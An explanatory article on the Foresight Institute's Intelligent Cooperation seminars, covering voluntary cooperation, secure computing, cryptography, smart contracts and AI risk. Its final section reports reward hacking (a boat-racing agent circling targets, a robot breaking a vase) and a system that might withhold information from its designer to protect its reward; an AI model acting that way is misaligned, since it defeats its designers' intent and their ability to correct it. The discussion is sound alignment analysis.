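# The Foresight Institute's Intelligent Cooperation seminars on AI safety and security

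## What is the seminar series, and what is it for?

The Intelligent Cooperation group is a series of online seminars that the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit in San Francisco, started in January 2021. The seminars cover how people, institutions and eventually AI systems with different goals can cooperate without force, and which technologies would help. Foresight still runs them, now as the Secure AI seminar group, and has posted many of the recordings on YouTube and its website. Almost everything on record about the series comes from Foresight.

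Christine Peterson, K. Eric Drexler and James Bennett founded Foresight in 1986 to promote nanotechnology, above all Drexler's proposal for machines that would build products with atomic precision. Serious critics of the proposal included the chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley, who argued in 2003 that such machines could not physically work. Drexler disputed this. Foresight has since taken up longevity, neurotechnology, space and AI. It moved its programmes online in 2020, after the pandemic began, and in January 2021 it launched four groups with monthly virtual keynotes (Foresight Institute, 2021). Intelligent Cooperation was one of these groups.

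Allison Duettmann, Mark S. Miller and Peterson set up the group around a book they were writing together. Foresight Institute's *Gaming the Future Ch. 1,2* gives their backgrounds. Duettmann is Foresight's president and chief executive, and studied philosophy and public policy with a focus on AI safety. Peterson writes on nanotechnology, longevity and computer security, and is often credited with introducing the term "open source software". Miller, a former Google researcher, is chief scientist of Agoric, a company that works on smart contracts (programs that automatically carry out the terms of an agreement, usually on a blockchain). Much of Miller's career has gone into designing secure programming languages, which probably explains much of what the seminars cover. King's *Intelligent Cooperation*, Foresight's December 2021 report on the programme, lists two of Miller's Agoric colleagues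 among the speakers.

At the opening session, the founders said that the group would meet monthly to hear keynotes on chapters of the draft, which is called "Voluntary Intelligent Cooperation" in Foresight Institute's *Intelligent Cooperation Intro*. They published it as *Gaming the Future*, first on the newsletter platform Substack and then as a 182-page book from Foresight's press. In a simplified version for the web forum LessWrong, also titled *Gaming the Future*, Duettmann (2024) thanks the seminar speakers for shaping the text. Four of the five endorsements on the book's sales page, Foresight Institute's *Gaming the Future*, come from people who had spoken in the 2021 series, which matters when weighing the book's reception.

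### The argument of the book

Duettmann, Miller and Peterson start from the fact that people want different things and that their wants change. The economist Robin Hanson made this case in an early seminar, which Foresight Institute's *Value Drift & Paretotropism* summarises. Children do not share all their parents' values, and people's own values shift over a lifetime. Hanson replies to those who fear this "value drift" that societies keep the peace through norms and laws, and have never done so by agreeing on values. Norms and laws are probably sturdier than any attempt to keep values fixed. Duettmann, Miller and Peterson conclude that aligning everyone on one plan for the future is hopeless, and that the better aim is a set of rules under which each party can pursue its own plan.

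They propose voluntary cooperation, in which each party is free to refuse a deal and so enters it only when it expects to gain. Duettmann calls a change Pareto-preferred when it makes at least one party better off and none worse off, and argues that voluntary dealings tend, "as a rule of thumb", to produce such changes.

Miller's talk "Paretotropism", given at the same session as Hanson's, explains this claim with a diagram. A dot in the middle marks the present state of the world. Outcomes that Alice prefers lie higher up, and outcomes that Bob prefers lie further to the right. If a change brings Alice a gain of *a* and Bob a gain of *b*, it is positive-sum when *a* + *b* > 0. It is Pareto-preferred when neither number is negative and at least one is above zero. Every Pareto-preferred change is positive-sum, but many positive-sum changes are not Pareto-preferred. For example, if *a* = 10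 and *b* = −4, the total goes up but Bob loses.

Bob therefore has reason to fight that change. Alice can foresee this, so she has reason to weaken Bob first. Bob can foresee that too and may strike before she does. They can end up at war, although neither wanted one, because each expected the other to attack. Miller calls this a Hobbesian trap, after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, and cites the Cold War as an example of the "first-strike instability" it creates. If both sides can rely on a rule that nobody imposes changes on anybody else, they no longer have this reason to strike first.

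Miller then drops the sum. Adding *a* to *b* assumes that Alice's gains and Bob's losses share a common scale, which is doubtful between two people and more doubtful between a person and an AI system. Miller keeps only each party's ranking of outcomes, as revealed by its choices. Rankings are enough to determine whether a change is Pareto-preferred, so the argument also covers minds very unlike human ones.

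Even without fear of attack, Alice and Bob may both want an outcome and fail to reach it, because partway through one of them is ahead and has no further reason to continue. A buyer who pays first, for instance, depends on a seller who already has the money. Miller's remedies are escrow (a third party holds the payment until the goods arrive), reputation, contracts, the rule of law and, more recently, blockchains. Miller replaced an earlier term, "paretotopia", with "paretotropism" because the earlier term suggests a state that a society could arrive at. The new term describes a tendency, like that of plants to grow towards light.

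Miller granted in the talk that a Pareto-preferred deal can still leave one side with very little, and that people often fight such deals because they find them unfair. In the questions afterwards, one participant asked how unequal bargaining power would change the diagrams, and the only reply was that such diagrams would be interesting to see. Another pointed out that people's preferences depend on one another, as when a parent accepts a loss for the sake of a child. The answer was that the diagrams are simplifications, which assume that the actors are independent.

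Consent also doesn't protect people outside the deal. A factory and its customers can both gain while the neighbours breathe the smoke. In one of the later seminars, Kate Sills of Agoric gave an example closer to the group's interests. In King's summary, she explained that when sellers invent unusual forms of property, every other buyer has to spend more effort checking what is on offer, though none of them signed anything. So "voluntary" implies "Pareto-preferred" only where outsiders come to no harm and the parties judge their own interests correctly, and the argument supports little more than Duettmann's "rule of thumb".

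*2. Skim the Manual* (Duettmann, 2025) also appeals to history, noting that around 1820 nine in ten people lived on less than $1.90 a day, compared with about one in ten in 2015, and that violent deaths have fallen over the long run, though less steadily of late. These changes are large, but they do not show that voluntary dealing was the cause. In the same series, Andrew McAfee of MIT gave part of the credit for falling pollution to the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act, which are compulsory.

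The next step is to make more deals possible. Many deals that would suit everyone involved never happen because the parties cannot find each other, agree on terms or trust each other to keep their word. Courts help, but they are too expensive for small disputes and work poorly between strangers in different countries. Duettmann hopes cryptography can help where courts fall short. In her account, the internet already makes information hard to suppress, cryptocurrency lets people hold money that no government controls, and smart contracts "might democratize the right of contract".

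Last comes defence, since voluntary dealing is worth little if someone can destroy or conquer the other parties. In Foresight Institute's *7. Defend Against Physical Threats*, a chapter of the Substack edition, the authors describe two traps. They call the first "small kills all". A nuclear weapon takes a large organisation and special materials, but the means to make a dangerous pathogen are getting cheaper, so that ever fewer people can do ever more damage. The second trap is the obvious response to the first, a world government with the surveillance and the weapons to stop every such attempt. The authors have several objections to it:

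- Such a government would consist of individuals too, and some of them could be malicious.
- The more power an office carries, the harder people compete for it, and not all of them will mean well.
- Even good rulers could face extortion or a coup.
- States that feared a takeover might attack before it was complete, which is the Hobbesian trap again.

Instead of central control, the authors propose "active shields", networks of sensors and automated defences that detect and respond to attacks. Many parties would run these networks and watch one another, and if one went rogue, the rest would need enough force to stop it. The sensors would encrypt the data they collected to limit prying. The authors also favour a multipolar scenario for AI, meaning a future with many powerful AI systems or AI-using actors, none of which dominates. Duettmann argues that a single dominant actor could break the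 rules without fear of any response.

The book's case against a world government is stronger than its case for the replacement, an active shield. Nobody has built a shield of this kind, and the book admits that doing so would not be easy. It says readers should be "aghast" at the degree of surveillance required, because the preparations for a biological or molecular weapon can fit in a small laboratory. A coalition strong enough to crush a rogue member could also crush an innocent one. The shield would act on people who never agreed to it, which is hard to reconcile with the book's focus on consent.

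### How the seminars work

A session is a guest's talk followed by questions. According to Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Seminar Group*, the group meets online each month. Some sessions are off the record, and Foresight records others for publication. An annual subscription lets people take part live and attend the unrecorded sessions. On an earlier page, Foresight instead asked for a donation and offered subsidised places. Tickets for its *Secure AI Tech Tree Launch*, a seminar on Foresight's map of the technologies it thinks secure AI needs, were pay-what-you-want, with $10 suggested.

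Foresight also published written summaries of the 2021 sessions, several of them by James Risberg. These informal summaries condense and paraphrase the discussion and often leave out who asked or answered a question, so the recordings are a better source for a speaker's exact words.

### The 2021 programme

The first year was busier than "monthly" suggests. King names 44 keynote speakers and has entries for 30 talks. Three pairs of talks share a recording, which leaves 27 recordings, or more than two a month. Sorted by their main subject, the 30 talks fall out roughly like this:

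| Subject | Talks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Blockchains, smart contracts and decentralised networks | 9 | Arthur Breitman on how to govern a blockchain; Zooko Wilcox and Howard Wu on zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true and reveal nothing else |
| Economics and markets | 6 | Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, on how markets discover prices; Tyler Cowen on sustained economic growth as a moral aim |
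| Values, politics and social organisation | 6 | Robin Hanson on value drift; Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, on radical transparency in government |
| War, surveillance and computer security | 3 | Daniel Ellsberg on the risk of nuclear war; Gernot Heiser on seL4, an operating-system core with a mathematical proof of its security |
| Space and extraterrestrial life | 3 | David Friedman and James Bennett on property in space; Anders Sandberg on dealings with alien civilisations |
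| AI | 3 | Gillian Hadfield on contracts and AI alignment; Peter Norvig on the standard AI textbook; Zhu Xiaohu on AI safety |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Richard Craib's talk about Numerai, a hedge fund that pays outsiders for machine-learning models, is counted here under blockchains because it focused on a cryptocurrency staking scheme. A Foresight Institute archive page also lists a session on AI and privacy, with Richard Mallah and Georgios Kaissis, that King's report omits. But AI was only a small part of the first year under any reasonable classification. Cryptocurrency and related topics took up about three times as much of it.

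At least some of the report's dates are probably when the Foresight Institute posted the recordings, rather than when the sessions took place. King dates the founders' introduction to 18 May 2021, three months after the talks by Hanson and Miller, but a Foresight newsletter places it first. An unrelated session on contracts is also dated 18 May.

### From Intelligent Cooperation to Secure AI

Foresight relaunched the group at the start of 2022. Foresight Institute's *2022 Group launch* (2022) lists the group's topics as AI, machine learning, distributed and quantum computing, and cryptography, and does not mention economics. The announcement prioritized in-person meetings and promised a book club from March. Duettmann, Peterson and Miller eventually held the club on Sundays in May and June for paying subscribers to the book's Substack edition, and offered bounties for ideas that would improve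 the book.

The group kept its old name for some time after that, and Foresight gives no date for the change. The nearest thing to evidence is a Foresight video description reproduced in Lifeboat Foundation's *ASI Risks*. In it, Foresight invites viewers to a "secure AI online seminar group" and advertises a workshop as relevant until 10 October 2025, so the new name was in use before then. The two names may have overlapped. In Foresight Institute's *It's Time to Harvest the Secure AI Tech Tree*, Foresight announced a talk by Andrew Trask, founder of the privacy-technology nonprofit OpenMined, as an Intelligent Cooperation event, and it now lists the same talk under Secure AI. Secure AI has replaced Intelligent Cooperation in the current list of five groups in Foresight Institute's *Seminar Groups*.

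The subject matter has changed along with the name. Six of the eight recordings on the Foresight Institute page for the present group are mainly about AI, including talks on holding AI agents accountable, AI for drug discovery and the uneven abilities of current models. The other two are about insecure hardware and getting research out of the laboratory. Not all the speakers share the founders' sense of what is at stake. In the Foresight Institute's *Everything You've Heard About AI is Wrong*, the writer and investor Ramez Naam sees no sign of either an AI utopia or an AI dystopia.

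In its archive, Foresight has used the label "Intelligent Cooperation" for short videos by its fellows and talks from separate workshops, as well as for the seminars. The best-known workshop talk is Jan Leike's on aligning superintelligent AI, given when he was head of alignment at OpenAI. Its title includes the tag "@ Intelligent Cooperation Workshop", which is the easiest way to tell a workshop talk from a seminar.

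## What do the talks on security, cryptography and contracts explain?

At the group's opening session in 2021, Mark Miller claimed that the world's software is "not just insecure, it's insecurable". According to the Foresight Institute's summary, he said that engineers have known how to build secure systems since the 1970s, but that markets reward functionality rather than security. He also expected automated AI hacking tools to put every system under far more pressure than before.

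Gernot Heiser, an operating-systems researcher at UNSW Sydney who spoke later that year, has published figures that show why repair alone won't work. Heiser (2023), in *The seL4 Microkernel*, cites a rule of thumb of one to five bugs per 1,000 lines of good code. The core of Windows or Linux has tens of millions of lines. Even at the low end, ten million lines would contain 10,000 bugs. Many of those are harmless, but an attacker may need only one that hasn't been fixed. Miller's claim is best read as applying to this kind of design, since he thinks a different design could be secure.

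### Object capabilities

Miller has designed two programming languages, E and Dr. SES, around the object capability, an unforgeable reference that names a resource in a program and grants the right to use it. In slides on the identity of AI agents, Vargas traces the underlying idea, capability security, to a 1966 paper by Dennis and Van Horn.

Suppose Alice downloads a program that counts the words in a document. On an ordinary computer, she types the name of her essay, and the program calls the operating system to open that file. The system allows this because Alice has permission to open the essay and the program runs with all her permissions. But those permissions also cover her tax return and her saved passwords. A malicious word counter can therefore read everything Alice can read, and so can a legitimate one that an attacker has taken over.

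In an object-capability system, the word counter starts with no access to any file and has no command for opening a file by name. Alice picks her essay from a list, and the system passes the program a reference to that essay. The program can't build a reference to the tax return, because the language offers no way to make one out of text or numbers. Alice can also pass a reference that allows reading but not writing, or one she can cancel later.

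This limits the damage a program can do, but the program can still misuse the access it has. If Alice also gives the word counter a reference to her internet connection, it can send her essay to a stranger without breaking any rule. Someone has to work out what access each program needs, and a user who approves every request loses the protection. The scheme also depends on the software underneath. For example, a bug in the operating system could let the word counter bypass its references altogether.

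### seL4 and formal verification

Heiser's talk was about that lower layer. An operating system's kernel is the part with unrestricted control of the machine. In Windows and Linux, it includes many device drivers, file systems and network code, so a fault in any of them can expose everything else. A microkernel keeps only the functions that need full control, mainly allocating memory and processor time and passing messages between programs. Drivers and file systems run as ordinary programs, isolated from one another. seL4, the microkernel that Heiser's group built, uses capabilities to control which program can reach which memory, device or other program.

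seL4 has only about 10,000 lines of C, which is small enough for formal verification, a mathematical proof, checked by computer, that a program meets a written specification. The specification describes what each operation of the kernel should do, and the proof shows that the C code never does anything the specification rules out. Heiser, in *The seL4 Foundation*, dates the first such proof to 2009, for 32-bit Arm processors, and says no operating-system kernel had one before. The group then proved that the binary code, which the processor actually runs, also behaves correctly, so users no longer have to trust the compiler that produced it. ACM's *Making Trusted Systems Trustworthy*, the abstract of a lecture on seL4, mentions further proofs that the kernel can enforce confidentiality, integrity and availability. Roughly, one program can't read another's data, alter it or cut off access to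 it unless its capabilities allow this.

Heiser (2022), in *Securing The Kernel*, lists some of the errors that the proof excludes, such as reading past the end of an array or failing on badly formed input. Ng, in *Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, gives the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 as an example of the damage such errors can do. CrowdStrike's security software was built for 20 input fields and an update supplied 21, so it read memory outside its bounds and crashed the system. The software ran inside the Windows kernel. On a microkernel system it would normally run outside the kernel, where its failure would be less likely to crash the whole machine.

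Heiser says in *SeL4* that by 2021 the proof had grown to more than one million lines, or about 100 for each line of C. At that ratio, a ten-million-line kernel would need a billion lines of proof, far more than a team could write by hand. A team also has to repeat at least part of the work for each type of processor. Trustworthy Systems, Heiser's research group, announced in 2021 that it had extended the security proofs from 32-bit Arm to RISC-V.

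Heiser reported that seL4 was already in use in cars, aircraft, defence and space. It suits such equipment better than a laptop. According to the ACM abstract, trustworthy PCs and servers are still years away because so much other software has to run on top of the kernel. The proof doesn't cover that software, so a payment program on seL4 can still send money to the wrong account, but it can't take over the rest of the machine by exploiting a kernel bug that the proof rules out.

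The proof also rests on assumptions about the hardware, and the specification leaves out how long operations take. Two programs that share a processor usually share its cache, a small store of recently used data. One program can time its own memory accesses to work out which parts of the cache the other has used, and can sometimes recover a secret key from the pattern. In 2021 Heiser listed "time protection", which would prevent such leaks, as unfinished research. In another attack, Rowhammer, a program reads the same row of memory cells so often that bits flip in the rows beside it, which violates the proof's assumption that memory keeps what the kernel wrote there. Foresight Institute Radio's *Eliezer Yudkowsky vs Mark Miller* lists seL4 and Rowhammer among the topics of a later debate between Miller and Yudkowsky, a decision theorist.

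### Chips that users can check

ML Sudo and Quintus Kilbourn discussed the hardware problem in a recent seminar, "Hardware is Broken. We are fixing it." They want to fix the trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor that should keep data secret even from the machine's owner. The chip can also sign a statement identifying the program it is running. A hospital could use this to send patient records to a rented computer without trusting the company that rents it out. But the hospital would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and it has no practical way to check the chip.

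In *"Secure" devices in an insecure world*, ML Sudo says that these environments are less secure than people think, and presents Project SOVereign as an attempt to build a fully verifiable chip that is as open source as possible. According to Foresight Institute's *Sudo ML*, the project aims to let users confirm that a chip runs exactly as intended, with no back doors.

Publishing a chip's design is easier than checking that the finished chip matches it. A programmer who distrusts a piece of open-source software can compile it and compare the result with the distributed version. Nobody can do the same with a chip at home, and someone could alter the chip at the factory or in transit without changing the published design. *Open Source is Insufficient to Solve Trust Problems in Hardware*, a talk at the German hacker congress 36C3, made this objection before Project SOVereign's seminar. The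 project will have to show how a user can inspect the finished silicon without destroying it.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

Cryptography sometimes lets people check a result without trusting the machine that produced it. Zooko Wilcox of the Electric Coin Company, which developed the cryptocurrency Zcash, and Howard Wu of the blockchain company Aleo spoke about zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

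A standard example shows how this is possible. Alice has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical. Bob is colour-blind and doubts that they differ. He hides them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. Alice tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she would have to guess, and would be right half the time. Her chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row would be 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. Bob ends up convinced that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

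The digital version starts from a program *C* that everyone can inspect. Alice proves that she knows a secret *w* that makes *C*(*x*, *w*) true, where *x* is public. In a private Zcash payment, *w* includes the amount and Alice's keys. The program checks that she owns the coins, that she has not spent them before and that the payment creates no new money. Instead of answering rounds of questions, Alice sends a single message that anyone can check.

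King summarises two problems that such proofs could solve for blockchains. On most blockchains, every miner (a computer that processes transactions) must run every transaction again to check it, which keeps programs small and slow. The miners' operators can also see the details of transactions, so an operator who notices a large buy order can buy first and profit when the price rises.

Bob does not need to rerun Alice's computation if she gives him a proof that she ran it correctly, and the proof is much quicker to check than the computation is to run. Wilcox described Halo 2, a system that makes such proofs recursive, meaning that one proof can show that an earlier proof was checked. Suppose, for illustration, that a computation of a million steps is split into 1,000 blocks. Alice first proves that she ran block 1 correctly. Her proof for block 2 shows that she ran block 2 from the point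 where block 1 ended, and that she checked the proof for block 1 and found it valid. Her proof for block 3 shows the same for block 3 and the proof for block 2, and so on. Bob needs to check only the last proof, because it could not be valid unless all the earlier ones were. Alice still does all the computing and has the extra work of producing the proofs, but Bob's work stays small however long the computation is.

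Bob learns only that Alice ran this program on some input. If a bank's program approves anyone with an income above $50,000, Alice can prove that it approved her, but she may have made up the income. The program would also need to check for an employer's digital signature. Similarly, if a payment program doesn't check whether coins were already spent, someone can spend the same coins twice and still provide a valid proof.

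Researchers outside Foresight now hope to use the same tools on AI companies. In May 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety brought together more than 100 people to discuss how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about an AI system without unrestricted access to it. The programme included zero-knowledge proofs and formal verification, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

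### Smart contracts and the facts they depend on

A smart contract applies the same idea of checkable code to an agreement. Suppose Bob orders a machine part from Alice, whom he has never met. He pays into a program on a blockchain. The program sends the money to Alice if the part arrives by 1 June and otherwise returns it to Bob. Once the program is running, neither of them can change its terms, and they don't need a court to enforce them.

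However, the program can't detect when the part arrives, so someone has to report it, and that person may lie. Blockchain developers call this the oracle problem. On Augur, a betting platform featured in one of the 2021 seminars, people report outcomes and others can put down money to dispute them.

Chip Morningstar of Agoric pointed out that a machine can monitor a delivery date but can't judge the quality of what Alice delivered. He proposed a split contract, in which software handles the clauses it can check and people interpret the rest. At the same session, Federico Ast presented Kleros, an online court whose anonymous jurors put down a deposit and lose it if they vote against the majority. This gives each juror a reason to predict how the others will vote. The best prediction is probably the truth when the evidence is clear, but when it's unclear, a juror who has spotted something the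 others missed does better to keep quiet about it.

Gillian Hadfield's talk on incomplete contracts and AI starts from the fact that no list of conditions covers every circumstance. The founders made modest claims for smart contracts at the opening session. When a participant asked where people were using them, the answer was finance and digital collectibles, with "not much else" so far.

### Paying for things that everyone can use

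Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, discussed an agreement that could run as a smart contract. Public goods, such as open-source software, benefit people whether or not they pay, so each person is tempted to let others pay. In an ordinary assurance contract, people pledge money on the condition that enough others do too. Nobody loses money if the fundraising fails, but anyone who expects it to fail has no reason to pledge, so it fails if everyone expects it to.

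Tabarrok's dominant assurance contract adds a bonus, which the organiser pays to everyone who pledged if the drive falls short. In an invented example, ten people each value a good at 15, and the organiser asks each of them to pledge 10. If the drive fails, nobody pays their pledge, and each pledger receives 1. The table shows what one person, Alice, gains or forgoes under two versions of the rules.

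| How many of the other nine pledge | All ten must pledge: Alice pledges | All ten must pledge: Alice refuses | Nine are enough: Alice pledges | Nine are enough: Alice refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 7 or fewer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

When the drive needs all ten people to pledge, pledging is Alice's dominant strategy, meaning it is her best choice whatever the others do. If the others all pledge, she pays 10 for a good worth 15. If any of them refuses, she collects the bonus. If she refuses, she gets nothing, because the drive can't succeed without her. The other nine are in the same position, so everyone pledges and the organiser never has to pay the bonus.

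When nine pledges are enough, the top row changes. If the other nine pledge, Alice gets the good whether or not she pays, so refusing earns her 15 and pledging earns her only 5. She still gains by being the ninth pledger, but she would rather be the one person who doesn't pay, and so would everyone else.

Requiring everyone to pledge isn't practical for a large group. If one of the ten values the good at only 8, that person would lose 2 by pledging if all the others pledged. One refusal makes the drive fail, and the organiser then owes nine bonuses. Someone who doesn't want the good at all might also pledge, hoping the drive fails and they receive the bonus. Organisers rarely know how much people would pay, so they would have to set a lower threshold and accept some free-riding.

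Tabarrok cited an experiment in which such bonuses raised the success rate of funding drives by 20–50%, enough for the bonuses to pay for themselves. Early pledges mattered most, and Tabarrok suggested offering a bonus specifically for them. King's summary omits the size of the groups, the sums at stake, and whether the increase is in percentage points. If 40% of drives succeed without a bonus, a rise of 20% could bring the rate to 48% or 60%. The result suggests that bonuses help even where the conditions for a dominant strategy don't hold, but it doesn't show how much they would help in a real campaign among strangers.

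### Accountability for AI agents

The people in these examples make their own pledges and payments, but AI agents increasingly act for them. The Foresight Institute's page for the current group lists a talk by Daniel Benarroch on this, "Never Trust An Agent: Accountability For Agentic AI". An agent might book travel with its user's credit card, using a model from one company and software from another. If it spends the money on the wrong thing, each party can blame the others. According to an article on AIhub, agents also act faster than people can step in, and the law was designed for human decisions made one after another.

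Vargas describes the technical side of the problem with a user called Sam. Sam has proved her identity and authorised her assistant, but other computers can't tell which agent is making a request in her name, so an attacker can slip in between. An object capability would limit what the assistant could do but would not by itself identify the assistant, because a capability works for whoever holds it. Foresight Institute's *Aurélien Nicolas* describes a Foresight-funded project to give agents identities and narrow permissions using zero-knowledge proofs. Such a system could show which agent made a payment and on whose authority, but not that the agent had understood its instructions, and a court would still have to decide who should bear any loss.

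### The Secure AI Tech Tree

Linda Petrini built the Secure AI Tech Tree, Foresight's map of technologies for secure AI, with funding for the final version from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI. Petrini, in *AI Tech Tree Launch*, presented it to the seminar group. According to the announcement on LessWrong, *Tech tree for secure multipolar AI*, it has five main branches:

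- a cooperative "ecosystem" of AI systems
- collaboration on AI that preserves privacy
- secure and robust AI
- transparent and verifiable AI
- aligned AI agents

Each branch divides into technical capabilities, the challenges that hold them back and possible solutions, and lists the laboratories and companies working on them. One challenge is that AI systems that learn alongside one another may come to act selfishly instead of reaching stable cooperation.

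A reader of the announcement asked what would stop someone from building a dangerous AI outside any such system. Another reader put the question to the tree's chatbot, which answered that no current technical or governance scheme could reliably prevent that. This is a serious gap in the approach, because safeguards on cooperating systems protect their users but do little about a developer who refuses to take part.

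Andrew Trask of OpenMined, also a researcher at DeepMind, raises a different problem in the abstract of his talk for the Foresight Institute. He praises the tree as one of the clearest and most complete surveys of the field, but says that nearly every solution on it must be combined with other branches, and that nobody has worked out what the combined system would look like.

Hospitals that want to train a model together without sharing their records need to combine several techniques. With federated learning, each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own computers and sends out only the changes to the model. Those changes can still reveal facts about patients. The hospitals can hide them with secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties compute a result without showing one another their inputs. To add three numbers this way, each of three hospitals splits its own number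 into three random-looking parts (12 might become 40, −55 and 27), keeps one part and sends one to each of the others. Each hospital then adds the parts it holds and announces the sum. The three sums add up to the correct total, although no hospital has seen another's number. A hospital could still send in nonsense, so a zero-knowledge proof that it had followed the agreed procedure would help. Even with all these protections, the finished model may have memorised something about a patient.

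Trask then asks in his abstract what incentives would lead anyone to build the combined system, and what blocks those incentives. He calls this potentially the last major hurdle to wide adoption. This resembles Miller's 2021 complaint that the market doesn't pay for security.

His answer probably follows OpenMined's *Introduction to Attribution-Based Control (ABC)*. A hospital that contributes records to an AI model loses control over how others use them, so many hospitals refuse. Privacy technology hides the records but doesn't let the hospital choose which predictions use them. Under attribution-based control, data owners would decide how much to contribute to each prediction, and users would decide which sources to rely on. OpenMined argues that current models don't allow this because training blends the data together and loses track of where each part came from. If owners kept control,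 they would have less reason to hold back, and OpenMined expects this to make over a million times more data and computing power available.

The explanation of why hospitals refuse is plausible, but the article does not show how OpenMined arrived at the figure of a million. It also treats false answers, biased models and loss of control over AI as largely the result of missing attribution, which is too much for one cause to explain. A user who knows which medical journal an answer came from can check it, but the journal may be wrong. Attribution also does not protect outsiders when the owner of the data and the user agree on a harmful purpose.

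## What do the speakers say about the danger from AI, and where do they disagree?

The organisers of the seminars expected there to be many AI systems, whereas many warnings about AI describe a single machine that becomes far more capable than anyone else and takes control. According to the Foresight Institute summary of the opening session, developers are building many systems for narrow tasks, within a society that changes along with them. As these systems become more intelligent, they will be in the position people are in now, pursuing their own goals in a world shaped mostly by others. If so, the rules that let people with different aims live together might work for AI systems too.

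Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, the book's chapter on AI, uses this to argue against building a "singleton", an AI system powerful enough to run the world. Duettmann, Miller and Peterson see two dangers in trying. One is the Hobbesian trap, in which rivals with nuclear weapons might strike early if they believed the system could work, even if it never could. The other is that everyone's future would depend on the finished system having good goals, and people disagree about what those are.

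They argue that civilisation is already a kind of superintelligence, because firms, markets and institutions solve problems that no individual could. They think it serves human interests fairly well because so many of its dealings are voluntary. They would therefore add AI systems to it as new members, most of them specialists selling services. Their model is the US Constitution, which gives each office limited power and sets the offices against one another instead of relying on perfect rulers. A user could control an AI agent by, for example, inspecting how it works, limiting its access, rewarding good work and monitoring the results. Each method has gaps that another may fill. For example, limited access can stop a bookkeeping agent from emptying an account but not from padding its bill, which monitoring might catch.

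The chapter then claims that nobody need worry about an AI system's goals if the system can pursue them only through voluntary dealings. A system that seeks ever more resources, for example, would be no threat if it had to buy them. The argument depends almost entirely on whether AI systems can be held to voluntary dealings.

Robin Hanson's talk on value drift supports the claim that peace doesn't require shared values. His examples were about humans, and the organisers extend the point to AI, but another part of the talk gives a reason to doubt that extension. Hanson proposed "futarchy", in which people vote on a society's goals and betting markets predict which policies would achieve them. He said that people often agree it might work but show no interest in trying it. According to the Foresight Institute's summary, he thinks this is because governance is largely a struggle for power, in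 which the losers submit and pretend that the winners are legitimate. If he is right, laws protect the weak only as far as the strong have reason to obey them, and very powerful AI systems might have little reason to do so.

### Incomplete contracts

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist then at the University of Toronto, shared the organisers' starting point. In her talk, *Incomplete Contracts & AI Alignment*, she asked how to fit AI systems into human institutions that already work, rather than how to give them a particular set of values. She also explained why this is hard.

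Real contracts are incomplete: they don't state what each party must do in every circumstance, although economists once hoped they could. People can't foresee every event, courts can't verify some of the events people do foresee, and writing down all the rest would cost too much. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Read literally, the promise requires delivery even if a hurricane has destroyed the crop, and payment even if the peas are rotten, which neither party meant.

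A reward function has the same problem. It gives an AI system a score for what it does in each situation, and training teaches the system to score highly. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing game. The system learned to circle the targets that gave points instead of finishing the race.

Hadfield's own example was a robot that carries boxes across a room. It earns 10 points per delivery and loses 1 point per second, and a vase stands in its path. Driving straight through takes 4 seconds and earns 6 points, while going round takes 6 seconds and earns 4. The robot knocks the vase over, because the vase doesn't appear in its reward. If the designer subtracts 20 points for a broken vase, the robot will go round. But the designer also has to think of other possible obstacles, such as a laptop or a sleeping cat.

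A human worker would walk round the vase even if the contract never mentioned it. Hadfield explained this with Adam Smith's idea that people ask themselves what an impartial spectator would think of them. Other people also enforce norms, with penalties from a raised eyebrow to prison. She concluded that AI systems need an equivalent ability to predict what a community would condemn, and should be cautious when they are unsure. A participant compared this to a child working out what might upset its mother, and she called that "not a bad model".

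Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a conflict arises as soon as a machine's stated reward differs from what people want, even if the machine, unlike a worker, has no private interests and only the goals its designer gave it. A system that expects its designer to change its reward might even withhold information to protect the old one.

Language models have since closed part of the gap, because they learn from human writing and can tell you that a robot shouldn't smash a vase. It is harder to make a system act on that knowledge when its reward favours something else. Hadfield (2025), in *Alignment is social*, argues that fixed documents such as constitutions aren't enough, and that AI systems should follow a society's norms as they change.

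This is a problem for the organisers because contracts and property rules work well only if the parties fill the gaps sensibly. Their chapter partly concedes the point, saying that shame and visible emotion limit how well people can deceive one another and that an AI system without such limits would be frightening. One participant at Hadfield's talk suggested recording an AI system's decisions on a blockchain, but Hadfield doubted that trust comes from perfect transparency. Judges give reasons for their rulings, and others check whether those reasons fit the community's way of deciding, without asking for a trace of the judge's brain activity. Hadfield wanted AI systems to justify their decisions in the same way, although a system could give acceptable reasons that had nothing to do with why it acted.

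A goal can also fail because the system learns something new. Zhu Xiaohu of the Center for Safe AGI spoke about this problem, which researchers call an ontological crisis. For example, a medical system built in 1700 might be given the goal of keeping each patient's four humours in balance, then discover that there are no humours. Its designers wanted healthy patients, but the written goal mentions only humours, so the system has to reinterpret it somehow. According to Foresight Institute's *Ontological anti-crisis and AI safety*, Zhu wants to use an "anti-crisis" to make general AI safer. In a profile for the Future of Life Institute, Zhu describes work on a theoretical foundation for the problem, using logic, game theory and the study of computational difficulty.

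### Systems that are safe alone but not together

Lewis Hammond points out in *Introduction to Cooperative AI* that most AI safety research deals with one agent at a time. Hammond was then acting director of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems can cooperate. Foresight released the talk on its podcast without naming the event, so the talk may not be part of the seminar series.

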